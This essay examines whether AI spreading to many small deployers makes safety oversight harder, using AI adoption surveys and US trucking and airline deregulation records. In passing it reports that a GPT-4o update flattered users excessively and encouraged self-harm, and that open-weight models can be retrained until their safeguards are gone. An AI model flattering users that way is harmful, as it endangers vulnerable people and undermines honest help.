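# Does the spread of AI to many small deployers make safety oversight harder?

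## What would it mean for oversight to become harder?

At first, a few large companies both built and ran the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Now organisations of every size use AI. A hospital may use it to summarise patients' notes, a letting agent to screen tenants, and a two-person software firm to answer customers. The spread of an AI capability from a few organisations to many is called diffusion. It poses a practical problem for governments enforcing safety rules, because inspectors who can visit five companies cannot visit five hundred thousand. Two of the fullest records of a similar change in other industries come from US airlines after 1978 and US trucking after 1980, when Congress let many more firms into both industries and left the safety rules in place.

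### Developers, deployers and the traces they leave

An AI developer trains a model, then uses it or supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the model. OpenAI is both, since it trains models and runs the chatbot ChatGPT. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, makes nearly the same distinction. Its *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. The definition has no size threshold, so it covers a sole trader as well as a ministry. The Act's term "provider" is somewhat broader than "developer", because it includes a firm that pays someone else to build a system and then sells it under its own name.

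How much an outsider can learn about a deployer depends a good deal on where its model runs. A hosted model runs on the computers of a supplier, either the model's developer or a cloud company. The deployer sends every request through those computers, so the supplier has the deployer's account, a payment record and usually some log of use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supplier can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its terms. A supplier can also withdraw a bad model. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company returned to the previous version.

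An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b this way, and Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, at over 3 million a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies, and the download count does not show how many organisations run the model or what they use it for. Users can switch off the filters that came with the model and train it further until its safeguards are gone. When a deployer runs such a model on its own machines, suppliers may have no record of it, and the only record may be the deployer's own logs, if it keeps them.

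The distinction is less sharp in practice, because cloud companies also host open-weight models, and a deployer that rents one leaves much the same traces as any other customer. Private companies hold those traces, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, concludes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test and monitor their systems, and that companies along the supply chain share little with one another. Hosting lets a supplier observe a deployer, but this helps a regulator only if the regulator can get the supplier to look or to hand over what it has seen.

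### Four things to measure

Oversight can become harder in at least four senses, and they need not move together.

The most familiar meaning is that more goes wrong for the same amount of activity. An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which harm can occur, such as miles driven, flights departed or tasks run. For AI, both numbers are poorly measured. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports, counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is much narrower. It covers only death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. *A pragmatic classification framework for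 AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported.

The gaps are also systematic. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US securities regulator, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. This bias is especially a problem for studying diffusion, because if small deployers have more failures but newspapers ignore them, the true failure rate can rise while the recorded rate stays flat.

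Exposure is even harder to measure. For driverless cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the autonomous miles that companies report to California's motor vehicle department as its denominator, which is a real measure of activity. For deepfakes, it has to estimate the number of tools in use from the "stars" that users give to software projects on GitHub, which is closer to a measure of popularity.

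In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an AI counterpart to deaths per vehicle mile. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and many of his co-authors come from insurance. They built an incident index from press-reported incidents, lawsuits and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a usage index from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. With both set to 1 in 2023, the incident index reached 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. The team also found a fall in 44 of the 45 variants it computed by leaving out one or two data series, but the size of the fall is much less certain. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold,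 so the ratio fell by only an eighth. Trout and colleagues give no absolute rate because they combine counts of different kinds of things, and they regard the true frequency of failures inside businesses as unknown. They also don't break the index down by size of deployer.

Compliance is separate from incidents. A trucking firm that falsifies its logbooks may go years without a crash, while a careful firm may have one through bad luck. Compliance is usually measured by the share of inspections that find violations, but that share also depends on which firms inspectors visit and how strict they are. *Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1988), a summary of a 1987 conference at Northwestern University, describes this problem in the airline industry. Several large carriers had paid penalties for falling below minimum standards, but part of the increase in penalties came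 from tougher enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Oversight also becomes harder when people who suffer harm cannot collect the damages a court awards them. A firm that could not pay is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to be careful. Congress had this problem in mind when it opened trucking to more competition. The *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* required at least $750,000 in insurance or other financial cover for vehicles hauling freight for hire between states, and at least $5 million for the most dangerous loads, such as bulk explosives and poison gas, though it allowed lower amounts for a transitional period.

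In the last sense, oversight becomes harder when the regulator's own reach shrinks. Reach includes inspection coverage (the share of regulated firms that the regulator examines in a year), the chance that it detects a breach, and whether its sanctions last. A fine or a ban achieves little against an owner who can close the firm and register another next week. A regulator that has no list of the firms under its rules cannot calculate its coverage, and open-weight models could put regulators in that position. Reach can shrink while safety improves. In the 1980s the FAA had many more airlines to oversee and, for some years, fewer resources for inspecting them, as Moses and Savage report, but accidents among the large jet carriers kept falling.

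### What Congress changed in 1978 and 1980

Until the late 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which interstate routes and controlled their fares. The Interstate Commerce Commission did much the same for trucking. Economic deregulation means removing such government limits on entry, routes and prices. It can leave safety rules in force, as it did for airlines and trucking.

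The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's power to keep an airline off a domestic passenger route because the public didn't need the service, effective at the end of 1981. It also ended the Board's control of domestic passenger fares at the start of 1983. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 stopped the Interstate Commerce Commission from rejecting a trucking firm merely because it would take business from an existing one, and loosened the limits on routes, goods and rates.

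The Board itself closed at the start of 1985. The trucking reform was less complete than people often suppose. Under the new entry test, as the GAO, Congress's audit agency, described it in 1981, an applicant had only to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" to provide some services, such as hauling food or serving a town without a regular carrier. For other services, it also had to show that the service met a public need. The Commission also kept some authority over rates, although the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) credits the Act with abolishing it. The Act created a zone of freedom, at first 10 percent up or down over a year, within which the Commission could not strike down a rate as too high or too low.

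Congress explicitly intended "no diminution of the high standard of safety" for the airlines, and it required the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on accidents, violations of safety rules, the staff needed for enforcement and the level of surveillance. These are close to the measures listed above, except that they leave out damages. In trucking, the safety rules grew. According to the National Academies, a 1986 law led to national minimum standards for commercial drivers' licences, and a dedicated federal safety agency followed in 2000.

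The two industries are useful comparisons because entry opened, the number of operators rose, safety rules continued to bind all of them, and officials were already counting miles and flights. But where safety rules tightened and vehicles improved in the same years, a falling accident rate shows only that any harm from new operators was smaller than the other gains. The comparison is also limited because cheap hosted access and published weights, rather than a statute, opened the way for AI deployers.

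### The number of firms and their share of the work

The arithmetic that connects many small operators to an industry's safety record is short. Expected incidents are the sum, over all firms, of each firm's exposure (*e*) multiplied by its incident rate (*r*):

expected incidents = *e*₁*r*₁ + *e*₂*r*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*r*ₙ

Dividing by total exposure gives the industry's average rate, weighted by each firm's share of the activity. Suppose large firms do all the work at a rate of 1.0. Small firms with a rate of 2.0 then enter, and the large firms improve to 0.9.

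| Small firms' share of activity | Small firms' part | Large firms' part | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before entry) | 0 | 1.00 × 1.0 = 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.20 × 2.0 = 0.400 | 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.720 | 1.120 |
| 5% | 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.100 | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.955 |

If small firms do a fifth of the work, the industry becomes 12 percent more dangerous per unit of work, even though every established firm has become safer. If they do a twentieth, it becomes 4.5 percent safer, even though small firms are still more than twice as dangerous as established ones. The break-even share is one-eleventh, or about 9 percent. A change in an industry's average caused by a change in who does the work is called a composition effect. In the 20 percent case, this effect raises the rate by 0.20, and the established firms' improvement lowers it by 0.08.

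Separating this effect from a general decline in care requires data on individual firms, because an industry average combines the two. The critics of deregulation whose arguments Moses and Savage collected feared both. They expected new firms to have inexperienced managers and old equipment, which would raise the average accident rate by changing the mix of firms. They also expected price competition to reduce maintenance and training everywhere, and to push drivers and pilots to work when they should not, which would raise accident rates at established firms too.

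Two limits of the formula matter for AI. First, total incidents can rise while the rate falls, if exposure grows fast enough. In Trout and colleagues' indices, incidents rose to nearly four times their 2023 level while the rate fell to a fifth of its 2023 level. Second, the sum counts a chatbot that invents a refund policy the same as a chatbot implicated in a death. If a small deployer can do as much damage in a single event as a large one, its small share of the activity is less reassuring than it appears in the table.

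The number of firms affects the average only through their share of the work, and many firms can together do only a small share. There were 31,908 long-distance carriers moving general freight by the full truckload in 2017, not counting drivers who own their truck and have no employees. The four largest took only about 15 percent of that business's revenue, according to the National Academies, so the work really was dispersed. By contrast, commuter airlines in the 1980s had about three times the accident rate of the large jet operators but accounted for less than 10 percent of trips, and the 20 biggest commuters handled most of those. Share also depends on what is counted, since small aircraft carry few people and a commuter airline's share of flights will exceed its share of passengers.

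The number of firms mainly affects the regulator's workload. If an agency can inspect 500 firms a year and the industry grows from 500 firms to 5,000, the share of firms it inspects drops from 100 percent to 10 percent. But if the 4,500 new firms do only 5 percent of the work, inspectors who keep visiting the original 500 still inspect the firms responsible for 95 percent of the activity. Whether the agency should worry more about its coverage of firms or of activity depends on how bad the worst event at an uninspected firm could be.

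Easier entry also doesn't always bring in new firms. GAO's *Status and Impact of the Motor Carrier Act of 1980* (1981) found that the early rise in competition came mainly from existing truckers expanding; over 11 months, new carriers filed only 14 percent of the new applications for operating authority. The firms that did start up later were often small, so studies of small firms and studies of new entrants (firms in their first years of operation) tend to cover many of the same companies. It still matters whether inexperience or size causes the accidents. If the cause is inexperience, the danger fades as a firm learns, and an early inspection is worth the money. If the cause is size, because a firm with three trucks cannot afford a safety manager, the danger lasts as long as the firm stays small.

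Even a firm's age can be hard to determine. Researchers at the Northwestern conference had trouble deciding whether a carrier such as the "new" Braniff Airlines was a new entrant or a continuation of the old airline. The difficulty is more general with AI, because a large, century-old bank can be new to running AI agents, yet a record of firm ages would class it as experienced.

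## How far has AI spread from a few large deployers to many small ones?

Between September 21 and October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent of US firms with employees used AI in some part of their business, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's regularly updated table, takes both figures from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Nearly all of these firms are small. But most AI-using firms were already small in 2023, when far fewer firms used AI, so the shift from large firms to small ones has been more in who runs models than in who uses them.

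### What the surveys count as use

The Census Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. That question left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The survey now asks whether the business used AI in "any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. The new wording immediately raised the share to about 18 percent (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026), so figures from before and after the change don't form a single trend.

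This survey counts a florist who asks a chatbot for an advertisement the same as a lender whose model screens loan applications. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of AI-using firms had it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, not to take tasks over. Only about 10 percent of the businesses responded, though that still produced some 117,000 answers. The survey also omits farms and businesses without employees, so it misses freelancers, the smallest deployers.

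The count of firms using AI probably misses some use, even among the firms it covers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. If these figures are accurate, at least one firm in twenty had employees using AI but did not count itself as a user. Such firms are unlikely to look up what the law requires of deployers.

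Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, uses a different measure. It counts firms with ten or more employees that use technologies such as text mining, speech recognition, computer vision or machine learning, according to the definition reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). By that measure, 8 percent of EU firms used AI in 2023, and Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) gives 20 percent for 2025. National figures for 2026 vary widely. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports 37 percent for Germany, up from 26 percent a year earlier, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports 55 percent for Finland, up 17 percentage points in a year.

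Executives report much more use than any of these. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. In the US part of that research, a November 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms that used AI employed 78 percent of the workforce. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, attributes much of the gap between that figure and the Census Bureau's 18 percent to weighting, because the executives' survey weights each firm by its workforce and large firms use AI more. Weighting now seems to explain less than Allen suggests, since Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment for roughly the same months and got 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. The rest presumably comes from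 the wording and from who answers the survey, both of which Allen also considers. The true level of use is therefore quite uncertain, but it is much clearer that large firms use AI more, because they lead in the Census, executives' and European figures.

### Most users are small, but most of the workforce is not

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six Census surveys up to October 4, 2026 for each size of firm. Allen gives the share of US firms and jobs that each size accounts for. Multiplying Willison's averages by Allen's shares gives a rough breakdown of deployers by firm size.

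| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of AI-using firms (estimate) | Share of jobs at AI-using firms (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 21–24% | 95% | 93% | 18% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 3% | 6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 2% | 67% |

Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up about 93 percent of deployers but employ less than a fifth of workers at AI-using firms. A regulator that examined only the largest 2 percent of deployers would reach the employers of two-thirds of those workers. The estimate assumes that AI use is uniform within each size class, but 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, finance and professional services use AI, so the table probably understates the largest employers' share.

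Headcount is a poor measure of exposure, though. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so a firm with thousands of employees may run fewer AI tasks than its size suggests. A two-person software company may run far more than its size suggests if its agents work through the night. The number of tasks each deployer runs would settle the question, but that data is in suppliers' logs.

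In late 2023, between 3 and 5 percent of firms in every size class used AI. At such similar rates, firms with fewer than 50 employees, which make up 95 percent of all firms, must already have made up more than nine-tenths of users. Since then, the number of deployers has multiplied, but the mix of firm sizes among them has barely changed. If a quarter of firms now use AI, the Census Bureau's sample of 1.2 million businesses alone should contain around 300,000 deployers, and the whole economy contains many more.

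The table overstates how much size matters among the smallest firms. Among firms with one to four employees, 23.3 percent used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine. Allen points to earlier research that found younger firms, which are often small, were active users of AI. The smallest firms seem to have adopted AI late. The Census Bureau found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. During that period, fewer than a fifth of firms with four or fewer employees used AI.

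Elsewhere the gap between large and small firms is wider. In Germany 73 percent of large firms and 33 percent of small ones used AI in 2026, according to Retail-News' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026). *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), from Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, gives 62.9 and 15.3 percent. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, use rose from 7 to 17.5 percent among small firms between 2023 and 2025 and from 30.4 to 52.1 percent among large ones, according to ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*. Small firms narrowed the gap in relative terms, since large firms went from more than four times as likely to use AI to about three times as likely, but the gap in percentage points grew by 11.

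### Many small deployers, few model suppliers

Small firms mostly use AI products that somebody else has built. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Most of those using AI relied on off-the-shelf products, and some were trying more tailored ones, including AI agents. The sample was not representative, but German evidence supports the same conclusion. *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen, 2026) found that six in ten firms in industry and related services used AI, often only through free tools.

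Far fewer companies supply AI models than deploy them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework for their most advanced models in 2025. This is only a rough guide to the number of leading developers, since a developer can train a powerful model without publishing a framework. Counting products would exaggerate the number of suppliers. For example, ChatGPT and Copilot, which the OECD (2026) suggests may have helped drive the recent growth in firms' use of AI, both originally ran on OpenAI's models.

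How many deployers use each of these suppliers is harder to establish. The Census Bureau's main question doesn't cover which company supplied the model or where it runs. Adding up the suppliers' customer totals would not give the number of deployers either, because one firm may have accounts with several suppliers, and a single account may serve thousands of firms.

In that last case, hosting gives the supplier less visibility than it seems to. Suppose a letting agent buys tenant-screening software from a small vendor, which sends the agent's requests to a hosted model. The model's supplier has the vendor's name and payment record, but may never learn that the letting agent exists. Similarly, an employee who signs up for a free tool with a personal email address looks to the supplier like a private individual, though the employer may well be a deployer under the EU AI Act. In both cases the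 supplier could still block a dangerous request or withdraw a faulty model, but it could not give a regulator a reliable list of the organisations involved.

### How close open-weight models come

A small organisation can avoid these suppliers by using an open-weight model, if the model is good enough and the organisation can run it. Researchers usually measure "good enough" as a time lag. They choose a level of performance on a set of tests and measure the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best models that the public can use.

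This lag understates the distance to the true frontier if developers hold stronger models that they have not released. It may overstate the distance for a deployer willing to use more computing power on each task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how repeated attempts and longer reasoning can get more capability out of an already trained model, and how software that gives a model tools and memory can turn a modest one into a capable agent. Someone with an older open-weight model can use both methods without asking its developer.

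The hardware needed to run a model depends mostly on the model's size. Memory in bytes is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, which would fill 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each but fill only about 60 at 4 bits. That fits on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a small firm can buy or rent. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters, however, needs about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, or at least seven such processors just to store its parameters.

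The largest open-weight models are often impractical for a small firm to run itself. It will probably rent one from a cloud company, so a supplier can again see how it uses the model. Firms are most likely to run small and medium-sized models locally, and these lag further behind the frontier than the headline figure.

Public counts don't show how many organisations run or modify their own AI models. Security researchers who scanned the internet in early 2026 found self-hosted model servers open to outside requests, but such scans count machines rather than organisations. A company with ten exposed servers appears ten times, a hobbyist's home computer appears once, and a properly secured server doesn't appear at all. Counts of altered models on public hosts such as Hugging Face are also unreliable, because one enthusiast can upload dozens of versions that nobody uses, while a firm that retrains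 a model for its own purposes has no reason to upload it.

### Three structures at once

Access to frontier models has recently narrowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic will still use such models itself, but will wait 14 days before using each new one for capabilities research. The newest capabilities therefore still have few deployers, mainly the developers themselves, and a regulator can identify and inspect them all with little difficulty.

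In ordinary business use, many deployers rely on a few suppliers. Such use includes the marketing copy, document analysis and information searches that dominate the Census answers, and probably most of the customer-service and screening tools that small firms buy ready-made. It also includes some work in which errors can injure people. According to Kent Applied, 27.6 percent of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the survey to October 4, slightly more than the average for all industries. The share among nursing and care homes was about half that among outpatient services such as doctors' offices. There are too many of these deployers to visit, but a change to one supplier's model, whether good or bad, can reach thousands of them at once.

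Deployers are most likely to use open-weight models when they have a reason to run a model on their own machines. A clinic may not want patients' notes to leave the building, and a software company with steady, heavy use may find its own hardware cheaper. A fraudster may want a model that has no safeguards and that no supplier can cut off. Because people planning misuse have this extra reason to choose local open-weight models, those models could account for a larger share of serious misuse than of overall use. A capability can start inside a developer, reach the public through hosted access, and appear some months later in weights that anyone can download. Controls on suppliers work best while the public can get the capability only through hosted access, and the open-weight lag roughly measures how long that period lasts.

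## Did truck crashes rise after small carriers were let into the market in 1980?

The fatal crash rate for large US trucks fell after Congress opened the industry to more competition. Large trucks were involved in 4.65 fatal crashes per 100 million miles they drove in 1980 and 1.95 in 2006, even though many thousands of small firms started hauling freight between those years. The rate for passenger vehicles fell almost as steeply, so most of the improvement probably came from changes that affected everyone on the road. It is harder to tell whether the new firms slowed the improvement, though they may have in the early 1980s.

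### How many carriers entered

A carrier is a firm that moves goods or passengers, and it can be one person with one truck. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* cites a count showing that the number of truckers with operating authority from the Interstate Commerce Commission doubled within six years of the 1980 Act. Later counts are far larger, mainly because they cover different things.

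| What the count covers | Date | Carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Truckers with Commission authority | 1980 | 18,045 |
| Truckers with Commission authority | 1986 | 36,948 |
| Active interstate carriers | 2000 | 526,056 |
| Active interstate carriers | 2019 | 602,542 |
| Active interstate carriers | 2022 | 813,844 |
| Active interstate carriers | 2023 | 787,189 |
| All registered carriers | June 2026 | 2,085,534 |

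The Commission's authority was a permit to haul other people's freight for hire, so a supermarket chain that ran its own trucks did not need one. The active count, from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), includes such private carriers, as well as bus companies and firms that carry hazardous materials within a single state. FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) treats a carrier as active if it holds current operating authority or has had some recorded activity in the past three years, such as an inspection, a crash or an updated registration form. A firm that sold its only truck two years ago can still be in the count. The largest figure, from FMCSA's *Registration Statistics* (2026), adds carriers that never leave their own state.

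FMCSA's *Budget Fiscal Year 2026* refers to "over 800,000 active motor carriers", and its *Budget Fiscal Year 2027* repeats the figure. That is 44 times the 18,045 truckers of 1980, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the earlier one would have left out most of the private carriers included in the later one. The closest modern equivalent is the number of active carriers that haul for hire at least some of the time, about 587,000 at the end of 2023. That group is still broader than the Commission's list, but the gap is so wide that the number of for-hire truckers has almost certainly grown many times over.

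Most carriers are tiny. According to the Department of Transportation's table *Active Interstate Carriers by Fleet Size*, half of the carriers that reported a fleet size in 2000 had a single vehicle, as did 54 percent in 2023. Carriers with one or two vehicles made up 69 percent of active carriers in 2023 but ran only 12 percent of the vehicles. The table leaves out many of the smallest operators, because drivers who own a truck can lease it and their labour to a larger carrier and work under that carrier's authority. The National Academies report that owner-operators, including those who lease to larger carriers, earn between 15 and 20 percent of the trucking industry's revenue.

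### The national crash record

FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025) combines a national census of fatal crashes with government estimates of how far each type of vehicle travels. The last column below is the truck rate divided by the passenger vehicle rate. A fatal collision between a truck and a car counts in both rates.

| Year | Fatal truck crashes | Truck miles (billions) | Fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles | Same rate for passenger vehicles | Truck rate ÷ passenger rate |
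|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3,722 | 81 | 4.58 | 2.84 | 1.61 |
| 1980 | 5,042 | 108 | 4.65 | 2.83 | 1.64 |
| 1985 | 4,841 | 124 | 3.92 | 2.11 | 1.86 |
| 1990 | 4,518 | 146 | 3.09 | 1.83 | 1.69 |
| 1995 | 4,194 | 178 | 2.35 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| 2006 | 4,350 | 223 | 1.95 | 1.23 | 1.59 |
| *New mileage method* | | | | | |
| 2007 | 4,204 | 304 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| 2009 | 2,983 | 288 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
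| 2022 | 5,279 | 331 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.35 |

Between 1980 and 2006, truck mileage doubled while the number of fatal crashes fell by 14 percent. Corsi (2012), in *Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation*, reported an even larger improvement, with the rate falling 77 percent, from 4.58 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.04 in 2009. Part of that fall comes from a change in how mileage was estimated. The Federal Highway Administration's figures for 2007 onwards use a new method that attributes more miles to large trucks. Estimated truck mileage rose by 37 percent in one year, so the crash rate dropped by 29 percent although the number of crashes hardly changed. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration warns that it is "misleading" to quote truck trends that span the two methods. If the new method accounts for the whole jump in mileage, the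 2009 rate would be about 1.4 under the old method, and the fall since 1975 would be about 69 percent.

The record since 2009 is worse. The truck rate rose by 54 percent between 2009 and 2022, while the passenger vehicle rate rose by 15 percent. Part of the truck increase again comes from changes in counting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which keeps the census of fatal crashes, reclassified 329 light pickups as large trucks in its 2016 data, which accounts for two-thirds of that year's increase in large trucks in fatal crashes. NHTSA changed its vehicle classes again for 2020. But the rate had already risen by a quarter by 2015, before either change. Starting from 2009 also exaggerates the rise, because that was a recession year with the fewest truck-crash deaths since the census began in 1975.

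The newest figures are somewhat better. NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) counts the trucks involved in fatal crashes, not the crashes themselves, so its numbers are slightly higher. Its rate fell from 1.77 per 100 million miles in 2022 to 1.58 in 2024, still above the 1.11 recorded in 2009. Truck crashes killed 5,340 people in 2024. That is 58 percent more than in 2009, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Total US road deaths fell again in 2025, but Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) notes that figures by vehicle type are available only through 2024.

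Firms that entered trucking in the early 1980s could hardly have caused a rise that began three decades later, but more recent entrants might have. The best recent test is the period from 2019 to 2022, when the number of active carriers grew by 35 percent and carriers with one vehicle made up three-quarters of the increase. The fatal crash rate for trucks rose by 6 percent over those years, but the rate for passenger vehicles rose by 19 percent, which suggests that something other than trucking firms made the roads more dangerous during the pandemic. NHTSA's measure of the truck rate was almost the same in 2023 (1.63) as in 2020 (1.62), although there were 23 percent more carriers. These are only a few unusual years, but they give little sign that the national rate rises with the number of carriers.

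### What else changed after 1980

Besides the national licensing standards that followed the 1986 law, several other changes could have lowered the crash rate regardless of the Act's effect. States used federal money to inspect more trucks at the roadside. Manufacturers built vehicles that protected people better in a crash, and road builders improved the highways. In 2004 FMCSA limited truckers' working days to 14 hours, including breaks.

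Drivers also drank less. The share of truck drivers killed in crashes who had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more fell from 17 percent in 1982 to 4 percent in 2006, according to IIHS. Among passenger vehicle drivers who died, the share fell from 51 to 33 percent. The drop among passenger vehicle drivers matters for trucking too, because the truck series counts every fatal crash that involves a truck, even if a drunk motorist caused it.

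Comparing trucks with passenger vehicles removes some of these shared influences. Between 1980 and 2006 the truck rate fell by 58 percent and the passenger vehicle rate by 57 percent. Private motorists went through no similar deregulation, because Congress had never controlled entry or prices for them. The nearly equal falls suggest that the 1980 Act had little long-run effect on the truck rate, or that its effects cancelled out.

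The early years look less reassuring. Between 1980 and 1985, while the number of truckers with Commission authority doubled, the fatal crash rate fell by 16 percent for trucks and 25 percent for passenger vehicles. If the truck rate had also fallen by 25 percent, there would have been about 560 fewer fatal truck crashes in 1985. The yearly figures from IIHS are also less reassuring for this period. Truck-crash deaths per 100 million truck miles fell from 6.1 in 1979 to 4.7 in 1982, but mostly in 1980 and 1982, when the economy was in recession for much of the year. The rate then barely changed until 1985.

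This is roughly what one would expect if inexperienced carriers were offsetting other improvements, but a fall in drink-driving could also explain it. Among passenger vehicle drivers killed in crashes, the share with high blood alcohol fell by eight percentage points between 1982 and 1985. Drink-driving happens mostly at night and on weekends, while truck crashes are more common on weekdays and during the day. In 2024, 47 percent of truck-crash deaths occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., compared with 28 percent of other road deaths. A campaign against drink-driving would therefore have helped passenger vehicles more than trucks and widened the gap between them, even if truckers drove as carefully as before. By 1995 the ratio was lower than before the Act.

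Tighter safety rules also complicate the comparison. The National Academies suggest that the federal government may have strengthened them partly out of concern that turnover among trucking firms would make the industry less vigilant. If so, the rules were partly a response to deregulation, and removing their effect from the figures would estimate the results of deregulation without tighter rules, a policy that nobody tried. The US record shows what happened when a government opened a market and tightened safety regulation within a few years, but it is much weaker evidence about opening a market and leaving enforcement unchanged.

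### Studies of the 1980 Act

Economists have tried to isolate the Act's effect with statistical models. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argued that earlier work had looked at only one way deregulation could affect crashes, in which competition lowers freight rates and so changes how much firms spend on safety. They added the removal of route restrictions and the change in firms' total mileage.

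A carrier that may choose its own route can avoid a dangerous road, or pick up a return load instead of driving home empty, which reduces the risk or mileage of moving a given amount of freight. But cheaper freight encourages customers to ship more, which puts more trucks on the road. The net effect on safety depends on the relative size of these three effects, so theory alone cannot show whether deregulation makes roads safer or more dangerous. Traynor and McCarthy estimated their model with accident data and found that deregulation had not made the highways less safe and may have made them safer.

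Traynor's doctoral thesis, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, concluded more firmly that the Act made trucks safer relative to other vehicles. The national ratio of fatal crash rates moved the other way until 1985, so his result must depend on the other factors in his model, or on the place and type of accident he studied. Alexander says Traynor's evidence comes from California and doubts that it applies to the whole country. A more basic problem for any study is that the Act applied to interstate trucking everywhere at once, which left no group of states under the old rules for comparison.

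Corsi, too, sees no direct link between deregulation and greater risk. However, his 2012 presentation lists this as a premise of the analysis and supports it mainly with the falling national crash rate. Other factors also affect that rate, so it cannot isolate the Act's effect. He also leaves open whether unprofitable carriers and new carriers are less safe than others.

A study of individual firms gives more support to the critics. *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates* (1992), a Virginia Tech dissertation, examined whether carriers in poor financial health had more preventable accidents in 1975–76 and 1985–86. The hypothesis was that the link would be stronger in the later period, because competition would force struggling firms to cut costs in ways that threaten safety. The link did become stronger among unionised firms and owner-operators, but it became weaker among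 non-union firms. The non-union result was surprising because those firms had no union contract to stop managers from changing work rules, so they should have found it easiest to cut corners.

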